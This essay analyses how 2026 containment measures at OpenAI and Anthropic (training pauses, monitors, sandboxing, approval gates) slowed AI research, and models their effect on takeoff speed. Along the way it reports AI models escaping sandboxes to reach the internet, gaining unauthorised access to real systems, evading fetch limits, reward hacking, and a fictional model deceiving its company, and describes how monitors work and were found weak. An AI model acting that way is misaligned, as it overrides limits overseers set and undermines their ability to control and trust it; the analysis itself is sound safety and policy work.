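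In the week after 7 August, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reports that the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

Those three numbers are enough to work out how large Astra's share had been. Let a be the share of GPUs that Astra-class work used before the restriction, so that other models used 1 − a. The rise in other work equals 85% of the fall in Astra work:

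0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

This gives a ≈ 0.255, or about a quarter. For every 100 GPUs in use before the restriction, the change was as follows:

| Work | Before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The total therefore fell by only about 2%, even though Astra-class work lost more than half its GPUs. OpenAI thinks researchers who could no longer use the GPUs for Astra ran other training and experiments on them, and some researchers told the company they had done so. A company with a backlog of experiments would probably respond this way.

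The comparison covers a single week, when teams were still recovering from the July shutdown. Some work on other models might have resumed that week even without the new restriction, in which case the restriction caused only part of the shift in GPUs. The total covers only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, so some of the missing 2% may have gone to other kinds of research.

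### What a busy processor does not measure

GPU allocation doesn't show how useful the replacement work was. If GPU time was equally valuable in all the work before the restriction, and the replacement work was half as valuable, the week's research would have lost 15.1 − (0.5 × 12.8) = 8.7% of its value, equivalent to about 15 hours. The loss would have been about 4 hours if the replacement work was just as valuable, and about 25 hours if it was worthless.

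The true value was probably in between. OpenAI had chosen to use those GPUs for Astra when it could have used them elsewhere, so it presumably valued the alternatives less. But the least valuable experiment running on one project may be only slightly better than the most valuable one waiting on another, so a company can move a small share of its compute without losing much. If it had to move most of its compute, it would run out of good alternatives.

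The delay to Astra could be much longer than any of these averages. After the restriction, Astra-class work had about 41% of its previous GPUs. An Astra project that once needed one week of processing would take almost two and a half weeks, and a workload that engineers had not yet moved would make no progress. If the next model depended on the delayed project's result, research on other models wouldn't make up the time.

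OpenAI's count of experiments doesn't rule out such a delay. The company ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a great deal over that period.

The starting point for the 59.2% figure was also unusual. Between 20 July and 6 August, most Astra-class runs, measured by GPU allocation, were meant to test the new safety and security measures. If the same was true just before 7 August, ordinary Astra research was using fewer than 12.8 of every 100 GPUs. Astra-class work then lost 15.1 of every 100 GPUs, so some of that loss must have come from the safeguard tests. Any tests that had finished would have released their GPUs even without a new restriction.

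For the same reason, the 2% fall is a poor measure of losses over the whole summer. It compares one restricted week with a period in which OpenAI had already shut down and rebuilt its container service, paused its main reinforcement learning and moved much of Astra's compute to testing safeguards. A comparison with early July would include those losses.

### How late Astra was

OpenAI's figure of "several weeks" covers delays to parts of both development and release, so it doesn't show how long the release alone was delayed. According to mtslive, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had implied in August that the pause might not affect the release at all. OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September, 45 days after the container shutdown on 20 July. If it had planned to release the model on or after the day of the shutdown, the release slipped by at most 45 days.

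The launch was also gradual. The Rundown AI reports that it began with selected organisations and that wider access was planned over the following days. A pause could therefore have delayed access for these organisations and for the general public by different amounts.

OpenAI's largest planned run restarted only six days before the announcement, so it probably contributed little to the version that customers first received. Most of the delay to that run would have affected later models. The interval between releases may therefore be a better measure than Astra's release date of how long the pause delayed OpenAI, but outsiders would need to know when OpenAI had planned to release those later models.

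### The monitoring that remained

The pause ended, but the monitoring that OpenAI expanded during it still uses processors. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI requires this whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. It requires monitoring for all of Astra's tool use.

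OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies widely between workloads. It adds a smaller share to a reinforcement learning run, because only part of the run is inference, in which the model produces attempts at a task. The rest is training, which adjusts the model's weights. If inference took 70% of a run's processor time, monitoring would add 14% to the total.

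The company would then complete about 12% fewer runs on a fixed number of fully used processors. After just under four months, it would have lost as much reinforcement learning as in a complete two-week halt. A company can avoid this delay by adding processors for the monitors, whereas extra processors don't help while all runs are paused. Still, the comparison suggests that a company could lose more reinforcement learning over a year to the lasting compute overhead than to the more publicized pause.

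### OpenAI's second halt

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That report dates the incident to 2 September, which means the halt lasted at most 29 days. Other accounts date it to 20 September, which would make the halt at most 11 days.

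Because this halt covered internal use, it could slow research unrelated to training those models. If the restricted models made research 20% faster than the older models agents could use instead, then by the formula for an evaluation gate, an 11-day hold would delay research by 1.8 days and a 29-day hold by 4.8 days. The interruption to training would add to this delay.

During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. One was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Agents may create the need for such repairs, but they can probably search for flaws much faster than people can, which may shorten the work.

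OpenAI's frontier training now runs without internet access. This replaces a temporary halt with a permanent access limit.

### Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic says it started reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, when it found cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could do this without escaping because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment.

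Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and internal ones for a short time. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules used to train a model, for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the environment pause as a pause in training unreleased models, but the training pause in Anthropic's own statement covers only the higher-risk environments.

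By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending either a manual review or a better version of an automated monitor. Anthropic said it had paused the training to gain time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

The new monitor checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. In evaluations, it blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm wastes the model's work on that task, but other tasks can continue. This should delay research much less than stopping every environment of the same kind.

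Anthropic doesn't say what it did with the idle processors. If it moved them to lower-risk environments, much as OpenAI moved its GPUs to other models, its total training may hardly have fallen. But the paused environments probably included many of the tasks that teach a model to use tools and networks, and training on safer tasks may not have been a good substitute.

### Anthropic's earlier security work

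Anthropic had already slowed some of its work in the spring. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. As part of the same effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound network traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Most of these changes came before the July incidents, although news reports in September described them alongside the summer pauses.

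If the 150 engineers each spent ten weeks on this, the work took about 29 person-years. Most of that would have delayed products rather than research. Anthropic also moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, which would have slowed research more directly, but it doesn't say how many it moved.

Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers flagged problems, but people had to decide each case, and staff couldn't filter or fix the problems as fast as they came in.

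During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Some rewarded cheating, and others were broken or misconfigured. Anthropic reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze delayed new environments, but the repairs probably recovered some of the lost time, because a model learns little of value from a task that is impossible to solve honestly. Even a company that completely trusted its agents would have needed to fix broken tasks.

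In February, one such problem had led Anthropic to return Mythos Preview to an earlier checkpoint and discard three days of reinforcement learning. The model had started to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and to earn rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The delay was at least those three days, plus whatever time the company needed to change the environments.

### Anthropic's loss of live internet access

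Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world effects as minimal.

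Many tests don't need the live web and can run as before. But to test how well a model does research online, the company now has to store copies of web pages or build simulated sites. If these aren't ready when a new model is, the evaluation gate can take longer. Once they are ready, they may make tests faster, and also easier to repeat because real websites change and go offline.

The restriction could also make some tests less informative, because a simulated website may give a model more reason to suspect that it is being tested. This was already a problem with Mythos Preview.

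### A cost of containment or of its failure

Better containment might have prevented the July and September halts, in which case they are a cost of having had too little containment. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical account. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied largely on "a single layer of defense" in its cyber evaluations.

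But the companies spent much of that time building controls that they would have needed eventually. The same engineering would also have taken people away from other work if they had done it in the spring. The breaches changed how much training had to wait for it. Suppose engineers need six weeks to harden an environment, and training has to stop for only the last two days while teams switch over. A company that does this in advance loses two days of training. If a breach makes it stop for two weeks, containment itself accounts for only two of the fourteen days, and the company loses the other twelve because it built the controls late.

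The delay from the Astra restriction of 7 August comes closer to being due to containment alone, because OpenAI restricted the model over what it might be able to do. OpenAI would have had reason to do this even if no agent had ever broken into Hugging Face. But some Astra workloads waited for weeks because the stricter environments weren't ready, and earlier preparation could have shortened that wait. The continuing delays from monitoring and from training without the internet are easier to attribute to containment, since they occur whether or not there is another incident.

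OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. To test one possible cause of its own incidents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Time spent repairing training environments may therefore prevent some later halts, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents.

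A control that prevents halts in research can save more time than it takes. Suppose a company has a 30% chance each quarter of a breach that stops its research for two weeks. If stricter controls cut that chance to 10% but slow all research by 1%, they take about 0.9 days a quarter and save an average of 2.8. If the chance of a breach were only 5% without them, the same controls would save at most 0.7 days a quarter on average, less than they take.

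Nobody knows these probabilities for a real company, but OpenAI's second halt came within about two months of the end of the first, despite weeks of hardening. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

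## How delay enters models of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The controls used in 2026 delayed particular training runs and models by days or weeks. If better AI speeds up later research, a delay today also postpones that speed-up, and the same control may delay every later model too. Containment could lengthen takeoff by a few per cent or make it many times as long, depending on whether it takes up a constant share of research, a share that grows with AI's abilities, or a fixed amount of time for each new model.

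### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of takeoff use some version of an equation that economists developed to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^k

A is the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work. dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is the research input, which combines the labour of people and agents with the processors available for experiments.

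The exponent k measures how strongly progress responds to research. Doubling R makes A rise 2^k times as fast, and k is below 1 if larger research efforts duplicate some of their work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives A's percentage growth rate, R^k / A^b. With k = 1 and b = 0.5, doubling the research input doubles the growth rate, and doubling the level of software cuts it by 29%.

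While people do the research, R rises mainly when a company hires staff or buys chips. Once AI agents do all the research, better software also raises R. If R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(k − b). If k/b is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves, which produces a software intelligence explosion. If k/b is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before.

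Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the two outcomes with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the number of papers triples again, the third doubling takes 4.5 months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need 1.5 months. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, all the doublings take less than eight months in total. Physical limits would stop the process before software became infinitely good.

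Eth and Davidson measure k/b as the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. For image recognition, an Epoch AI analysis gave a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. Central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adding improvements these figures miss, Eth and Davidson arrived at roughly 1 to 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 assuming a fixed stock of chips. Under that assumption, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%.

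### Combining labour and compute

Many models combine labour and experiment compute with a constant-elasticity formula:

R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, C is experiment compute, and α is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ (unrelated to the reviewer's utilisation in the queueing model) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the two are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below 0, a shortage of either limits R, and R can't exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × C however many agents the company runs. If the weights are equal and L and C both start at 1, that ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1 and 1.41 when ρ is −2.

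R grows in proportion to A only if both inputs do. That could happen even with a fixed stock of chips, because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. As Eth and Davidson point out, if researchers learned to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could experiment on one. In the formula, C would then stand for the experiments a company can run rather than the chips it owns. But as the best models grow, researchers may learn less about them from small experiments. If useful experiments have to grow too, C rises more slowly than A and may not rise at all.

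Controls affect different parts of this formula. An agent that waits for approval supplies less labour, so L falls. A monitor that runs on research processors lowers C. When a company keeps its best model out of research, as OpenAI partly did with Astra, the remaining agents do less useful work per hour, which also lowers L.

### When containment takes a constant share

If containment takes a constant share x of the research input R, progress at any given level of software is (1 − x)^k times as fast as it would otherwise be, and every milestone takes (1 − x)^(−k) times as long to reach. A 10% loss makes each milestone take 11% longer if k = 1 and 5% longer if k = 0.5. A constant loss doesn't change k/b, so it can't stop progress from accelerating.

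When k is below 1, stopping all research for a tenth of the time delays a company more than running continuously with a tenth fewer agents and processors. A company with fewer agents and processors can drop its least useful work first, which makes up for part of the loss. It makes no progress while research is stopped, so stopping for a fraction x of the time multiplies the length of the timetable by 1/(1 − x), whatever the value of k, which is an 11% increase when x is a tenth.

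Sandboxes and monitors come closest to taking a constant share, because they add a small overhead to each command an agent runs or each token it produces. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. If that share stays at 20% as models improve, monitoring will always lengthen the timetable by the same factor.

### When the share grows with capability

Containment may take a larger share as agents get more capable, because they propose more work than people can check, or because the company adds stricter controls. Suppose the research input that remains after containment grows as A^(1 − e) instead of A, where e measures how quickly the loss grows. Progress then accelerates only if:

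(1 − e) × k/b > 1

If k/b is 1.4, the central estimate for image recognition, acceleration stops once e exceeds 0.29. At that value, each doubling of A reduces the share of research that gets through by 18%. The reduction per doubling needed to stop acceleration is 11% when k/b is 1.2 and 29% when k/b is 2.

Containment can increase the time that ten software doublings take from months to years. Suppose that k = 1, b = 0.5, and the first doubling takes one month. Without containment, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and all ten take 3.3 months. With e = 0.5, every doubling takes a month, for a total of ten months. With e = 1, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and all ten take more than six years.

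In the last case, a fixed number of people at a company must approve every piece of research. After ten doublings, the company's agents could do about 1,000 times as much work, but people would approve no more than before. This is the growth-model version of Amdahl's law. If AI reviewers do the checking, their capacity grows along with the agents' output, and e could stay close to zero. Handing approval to AI therefore shortens the queue and may also let research keep accelerating when human approval would have stopped the acceleration.

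A real company wouldn't have a constant e. Approvals slow research only a little while reviewers have spare time. Once reviewers are fully occupied, waiting for approval cancels almost all of the gain from any further increase in the agents' output. Growth data from before that point would be of little use in predicting how much the limit on reviewers' time will matter.

Some controls tighten because research has sped up. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that the company has probably crossed it. If crossing such a threshold brings more reviews and tests, the loss grows by design with the speed of research. Eth and Davidson imagine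 people adding barriers whenever progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Progress could then stay close to steady exponential growth, which would otherwise require k/b to be almost exactly 1.

### A fixed wait for each generation

An evaluation gate or a long approval process may take the same time however quickly the agents built the new model. Suppose the first generation takes six months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is then less than 12 months, however many generations there are. A control that adds 10% to each generation's development time raises this limit to 13.2 months, but a gate that adds a month to each generation removes the limit.

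| Generations completed | No controls | 10% longer each | One-month gate each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 6.6 months | 7.0 months |
| 2 | 9.0 months | 9.9 months | 11.0 months |
| 3 | 10.5 months | 11.6 months | 13.5 months |
| 6 | 11.8 months | 13.0 months | 17.8 months |
| 12 | 12.0 months | 13.2 months | 24.0 months |

The gate adds 17% to the time the first generation takes, but it doubles the total time for twelve generations. From the seventh generation on, each new model takes slightly more than a month, nearly all of it spent at the gate. Speeding up the agents further could save at most a few days per generation.

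In the growth equation, generation times halve if k = 1, b = 0.5 and each generation is four times as good as the last. A one-month gate would then prevent progress from becoming unlimited, but software could still improve almost fourfold a month, or nearly 17 million times in a year.

A month is also much longer than the 24 hours that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of most internal use. A one-day gate would add only six days to the first six generations, and development would not take less than a day until the ninth generation.

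The example also assumes that agents stop working during the gate. If they continue with the previous model, which works half as fast as the new one, a one-month hold delays research by about half a month. Later, they could use the old model to finish a successor before the tests on the new one were complete. The company could then abandon the first tests and start testing the successor, so each model that reached the agents would contain more than one generation of improvements.

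A lag in the growth equation describes this arrangement better than a pause after each generation. If agents always use a model from a time H ago, research input depends on A(t − H), the level of software at that earlier time:

dA/dt = A(t)^(1 − b) × A(t − H)^k

If b is positive, A can't become infinite in a finite time under this equation. During any period of length H, the company can only use models it had already built when the period began, which limits how much research it can do. In the next period it can use the better models it built in this one, so progress can still accelerate from one period to the next if k/b is above 1.

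A one-month gate puts a firm limit on speed only if the improvement in each generation is capped. Training may impose such a cap if agents need to study one model in detail before they can design a better one. If they can fit several generations' worth of improvement into one, the gate delays takeoff but doesn't hold it to a steady pace.

### What published models include

Eth and Davidson deliberately leave containment out. They describe what happens if companies pursue their own short-term interests and social factors don't slow progress. But they consider the time needed to train each model, which affects takeoff in almost the same way as a gate. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the runs take 20 months in total. If each takes 75% as long, the total is eight months. Davidson estimated that retraining would multiply the time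 from fully automated AI research to strongly superhuman AI by about one to three.

They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because training runs could keep getting shorter. A company would use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner and the rest to train a better model. In the same calculation, a gate adds time to each generation. Ten training runs in the second example take about 7.5 months, and a one-month gate for each run would add another ten months. The total time stays limited only if the gates also keep getting shorter, which is plausible for automated tests but much less so for trials with human volunteers.

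The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), with three stages. Agents first automate all coding, then match the best human researcher, and then improve themselves without people. The second stage depends on research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which combines coding labour and experiment compute in a constant-elasticity formula. Software then improves according to the growth equation with k = 1.

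The AI Futures Model has no separate term for approvals, tests or restricted access, but its existing variables could represent their effects. Waiting for approval would reduce experiment throughput, monitoring would use some of the experiment compute, and an access limit could leave agents with worse research taste. The model ties research speed to the best AI the company has developed so far, so adding a gate would require a larger change to make speed depend on the best AI the agents are allowed to use.

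It is also easy to mistakenly enter waiting as a loss of agents, which underestimates its effect by about half. The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, because people or agents working in parallel partly get in each other's way. Removing a tenth of the agents therefore reduces the useful coding input by only about 5%. If every agent instead spends a tenth of its time waiting, each line of work slows by 10%.

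When the AI Futures Project published the model in December 2025, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of AI's effect on research speed faster than the last in 38% of its simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. A loss that grows with capability would matter most in simulations where doublings speed up only slightly, because it could make them slow down instead. Those simulations can still reach superintelligence later with more compute.

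In August 2026, the group changed how it fits the model to evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. It estimates how long the uplift minus one takes to double, then extends the trend, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2 and then to 3. Measurements of uplift already account for the time engineers spend approving agents' actions, but extending the trend assumes that this time will shrink about as quickly as everything else.

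METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive earlier forecast for November had given this figure less than a 4% chance. In the simulations that match it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers without AI, is February 2027. The date is later when they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because research accelerates more slowly in the simulations that remain than in most of the others. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

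All six forecasters expect this milestone in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition excludes a long pause or much stricter controls, but the forecast includes the containment Anthropic already had. METR measured progress over a period when the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks, so subtracting those delays from the forecast would count them twice. A modeller should adjust the forecast only for changes in containment since then, including longer waits caused by faster agents.

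Trammell's model also leaves out containment, but it has the limit most similar to human review. It sets research input equal to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. In conventional growth models, by contrast, a company with enough researchers can make progress as fast as it likes. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test several rounds of improvements.

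If that technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, takeoff proceeds as in the conventional model. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. The capacity to approve research could be a third limit in the same formula. Containment could also reduce the second limit, because agents in separate compartments can't learn from each other's results.

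Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), comes closer to including this kind of friction. In it, companies pay adjustment costs when they expand their computing power or other capital, so very rapid expansion is expensive. These costs represent how hard it is to increase production capacity, not safety checks. A similar term could represent the work of rebuilding research environments each time a company tightens its controls, but a wait for each new model would need a separate term.

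Published forecasts differ greatly in how much a fixed wait matters. In most simulations in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. That is one doubling every five to eleven months on average, so a one-month hold for each doubling would lengthen the timetable by roughly 9% to 22%. In the generation-time example, the same hold eventually takes up almost all the time. METR published that forecast in February, and its measurements at Anthropic now point to faster progress, so long holds matter more than the model implied.

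### Whether compute limits make delay cheap

Approval delays may hardly matter if experiments are already waiting for processors. The constant-elasticity formula shows how strong this argument is. The table gives the loss of research input when containment takes 20% of labour, assuming equal weights on labour and compute.

| Labour relative to compute | Loss if ρ = −1 | Loss if ρ = −0.155 |
|---|---|---|
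| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 7% |

With ρ at −1, losing a fifth of labour makes almost no difference once labour is abundant enough. With ρ at −0.155, the median value in the AI Futures Model, the effect of that loss shrinks much more slowly as labour grows. Labour and compute limit each other at both values, so the argument holds only if the compute bottleneck is severe.

The argument also counts against controls that use compute. With ten times as much labour as compute and ρ at −1, losing 20% of the labour reduces research by 2%, but losing 20% of the compute reduces it by 19%. Approvals would barely slow research in such a company, while monitors that run on research processors would slow it substantially. A severe bottleneck also limits takeoff itself, which leaves much less acceleration for approvals to slow. With ρ at −1 and equal weights, unlimited labour could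 at most double the research input unless experiments also came to need less compute.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues against a severe bottleneck. Its main author, Ryan Greenblatt, compares three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, with 4,000 employees, a year to work and 10 million H100s. SlowCorp has the same total computing but only a week to use it, and it has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers as good as the best human researchers, each working 50 times as fast.

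Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, roughly five weeks, to match SlowCorp's week of progress. But if computing power were almost the only thing that mattered, the two companies would make similar progress. Someone who thinks SlowCorp's disadvantages would severely limit its progress should expect AutomatedCorp's advantages to help a great deal, unless today's companies happen to be at the exact point where more labour stops being useful. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* estimates that AutomatedCorp would progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times.

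Greenblatt considers several reasons why the two comparisons might not be symmetrical. Extra workers become less useful as a company grows, so Greenblatt gives AutomatedCorp 50 times as many employees as NormalCorp, but SlowCorp only a fifth as many. After Greenblatt's discounts for parallel work, each difference in headcount is worth a factor of about three. People also lose time starting and switching tasks, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. And a few brilliant researchers may matter more than the quality of the rest, in which case raising everyone to their level would help less than removing them would hurt.

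A more fundamental objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so much more labour might add little without more chips. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much would gain little without more land. Greenblatt replies that AI research has advanced while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so it doesn't seem to depend on a narrow balance between staff and chips. Companies also can't simply hire much faster or much better employees, so today's balance reflects who is available to hire rather than the point at which better labour would stop helping.

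The comparison suggests that long waits for approval could slow automated research considerably. One of AutomatedCorp's workers would finish 40 hours of human work in 48 minutes. If it then waited eight hours for approval, the whole cycle would take 8.8 hours, and its effective speed would fall from 50 times a person's to about 4.5 times. AutomatedCorp could start other projects during the wait, but it would lose most of its speed advantage on any series of experiments in which each depended on the last.

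But SlowCorp loses time, staff and talent all at once, so the guess of a tenfold difference doesn't show how much each contributes. AutomatedCorp would keep its 200,000 excellent workers even if they often had to wait for approval. If most of its advantage comes from good judgement about which experiments to run, approvals would slow it by much less than the fall from 50 to 4.5.

METR's measurements are better evidence than intuitions about imaginary companies. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without hitting a compute bottleneck, which rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view. The constant-elasticity formula is consistent with this if k = 1 and AI affects research only through labour. With equal weights, a speed-up of 1.7 would take about three times as much labour if ρ is −0.155, and 5.7 times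 as much if ρ is −1. If ρ is −2, no amount of labour would be enough, because the speed-up cannot exceed 1.41.

Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. Some improvements may work only at larger scales, so researchers would discover fewer of them if training compute stopped growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a speed-up of 1.7 is consistent with a ceiling of 2 or one far higher. The AI Futures Project is similarly uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour.

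If the true ceiling on the speed-up is near 2, Anthropic is already close to it, and further gains from AI labour should soon become small. Approvals would then delay research less each year, and a company would have good reason to accept more of them so it can use fewer processors on monitoring. If the speed-up instead passes 3 or 4 with little growth in experiment compute, AI labour is still valuable, and each hour that agents wait will hold up more progress than it does now.

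## Estimating the total slowdown

An estimate of the total slowdown has to combine agents' waiting time, processor time spent on monitoring and the late arrival of new models. Each published figure covers only one measure or event, and most are guesses.

### Published figures

The best measurement is the fall of about 2% in OpenAI's GPU use in the week after it restricted Astra, but it covers only one control. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) looks at a longer period and judges that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That total includes delays that containment didn't cause, since training runs can fail for many reasons. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks to cause no overall slowdown.

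The largest figure for a safety measure inside one company comes from the *AI 2027* scenario (2025). In one of its two endings, the fictional company OpenBrain finds that its best model, Agent-4, has been deceiving it. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that people can follow its thoughts. Agent-4 could make research on algorithms 70 times as fast, while Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast. Research with Safer-1 is therefore 71% slower, equivalent to losing 8.6 months of every year.

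This number is a guess about the effect of switching to a less capable model, and it doesn't cover sandboxes or approvals. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* says that people at the company also read experiment reports and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe) because they don't fully trust the AIs. Neither text separately estimates how long this reading takes. In the scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive also suggests keeping Agent-4 under closer monitoring and continuing at "almost-full-speed". The character has an interest in playing down the delay, but the scenario does seem to be based on the assumption that monitoring slows research far less than giving up the best model.

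Three other percentages in this work measure slowdowns that don't come from containment. *AI 2027* estimates that removing all of OpenBrain's human researchers in June 2027 would slow its research by 50%, because their ideas and feedback still help. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, forecasts that by December 2027 cyberattacks between the two sides will slow the leading Chinese project by 40% and OpenBrain by 5%.

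Dean gives no figure for how much a company's own security slows its research. The supplement forecasts that moving from the third of RAND's five security levels to the fifth would take about 12 months, even if it were a top government priority. In a poll at a security workshop in November 2024, 15 of 27 participants doubted that a government budget of more than $100 billion could bring a whole AI project to the fifth level within six months. Research would continue during the upgrade, so the upgrade wouldn't necessarily delay it by 12 months. Dean also expects OpenBrain to cut the number of employees with access to its most valuable recent ideas from 2,000 to 100 during 2027, but doesn't estimate how much research the company would lose.

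Some much larger figures are for deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The ten-year delay is the plan's goal, so it can't show how much delay containment would cause as a side effect. IFP, a US think tank, warns that the term "pacing" AI is vague and could cover many different policies.

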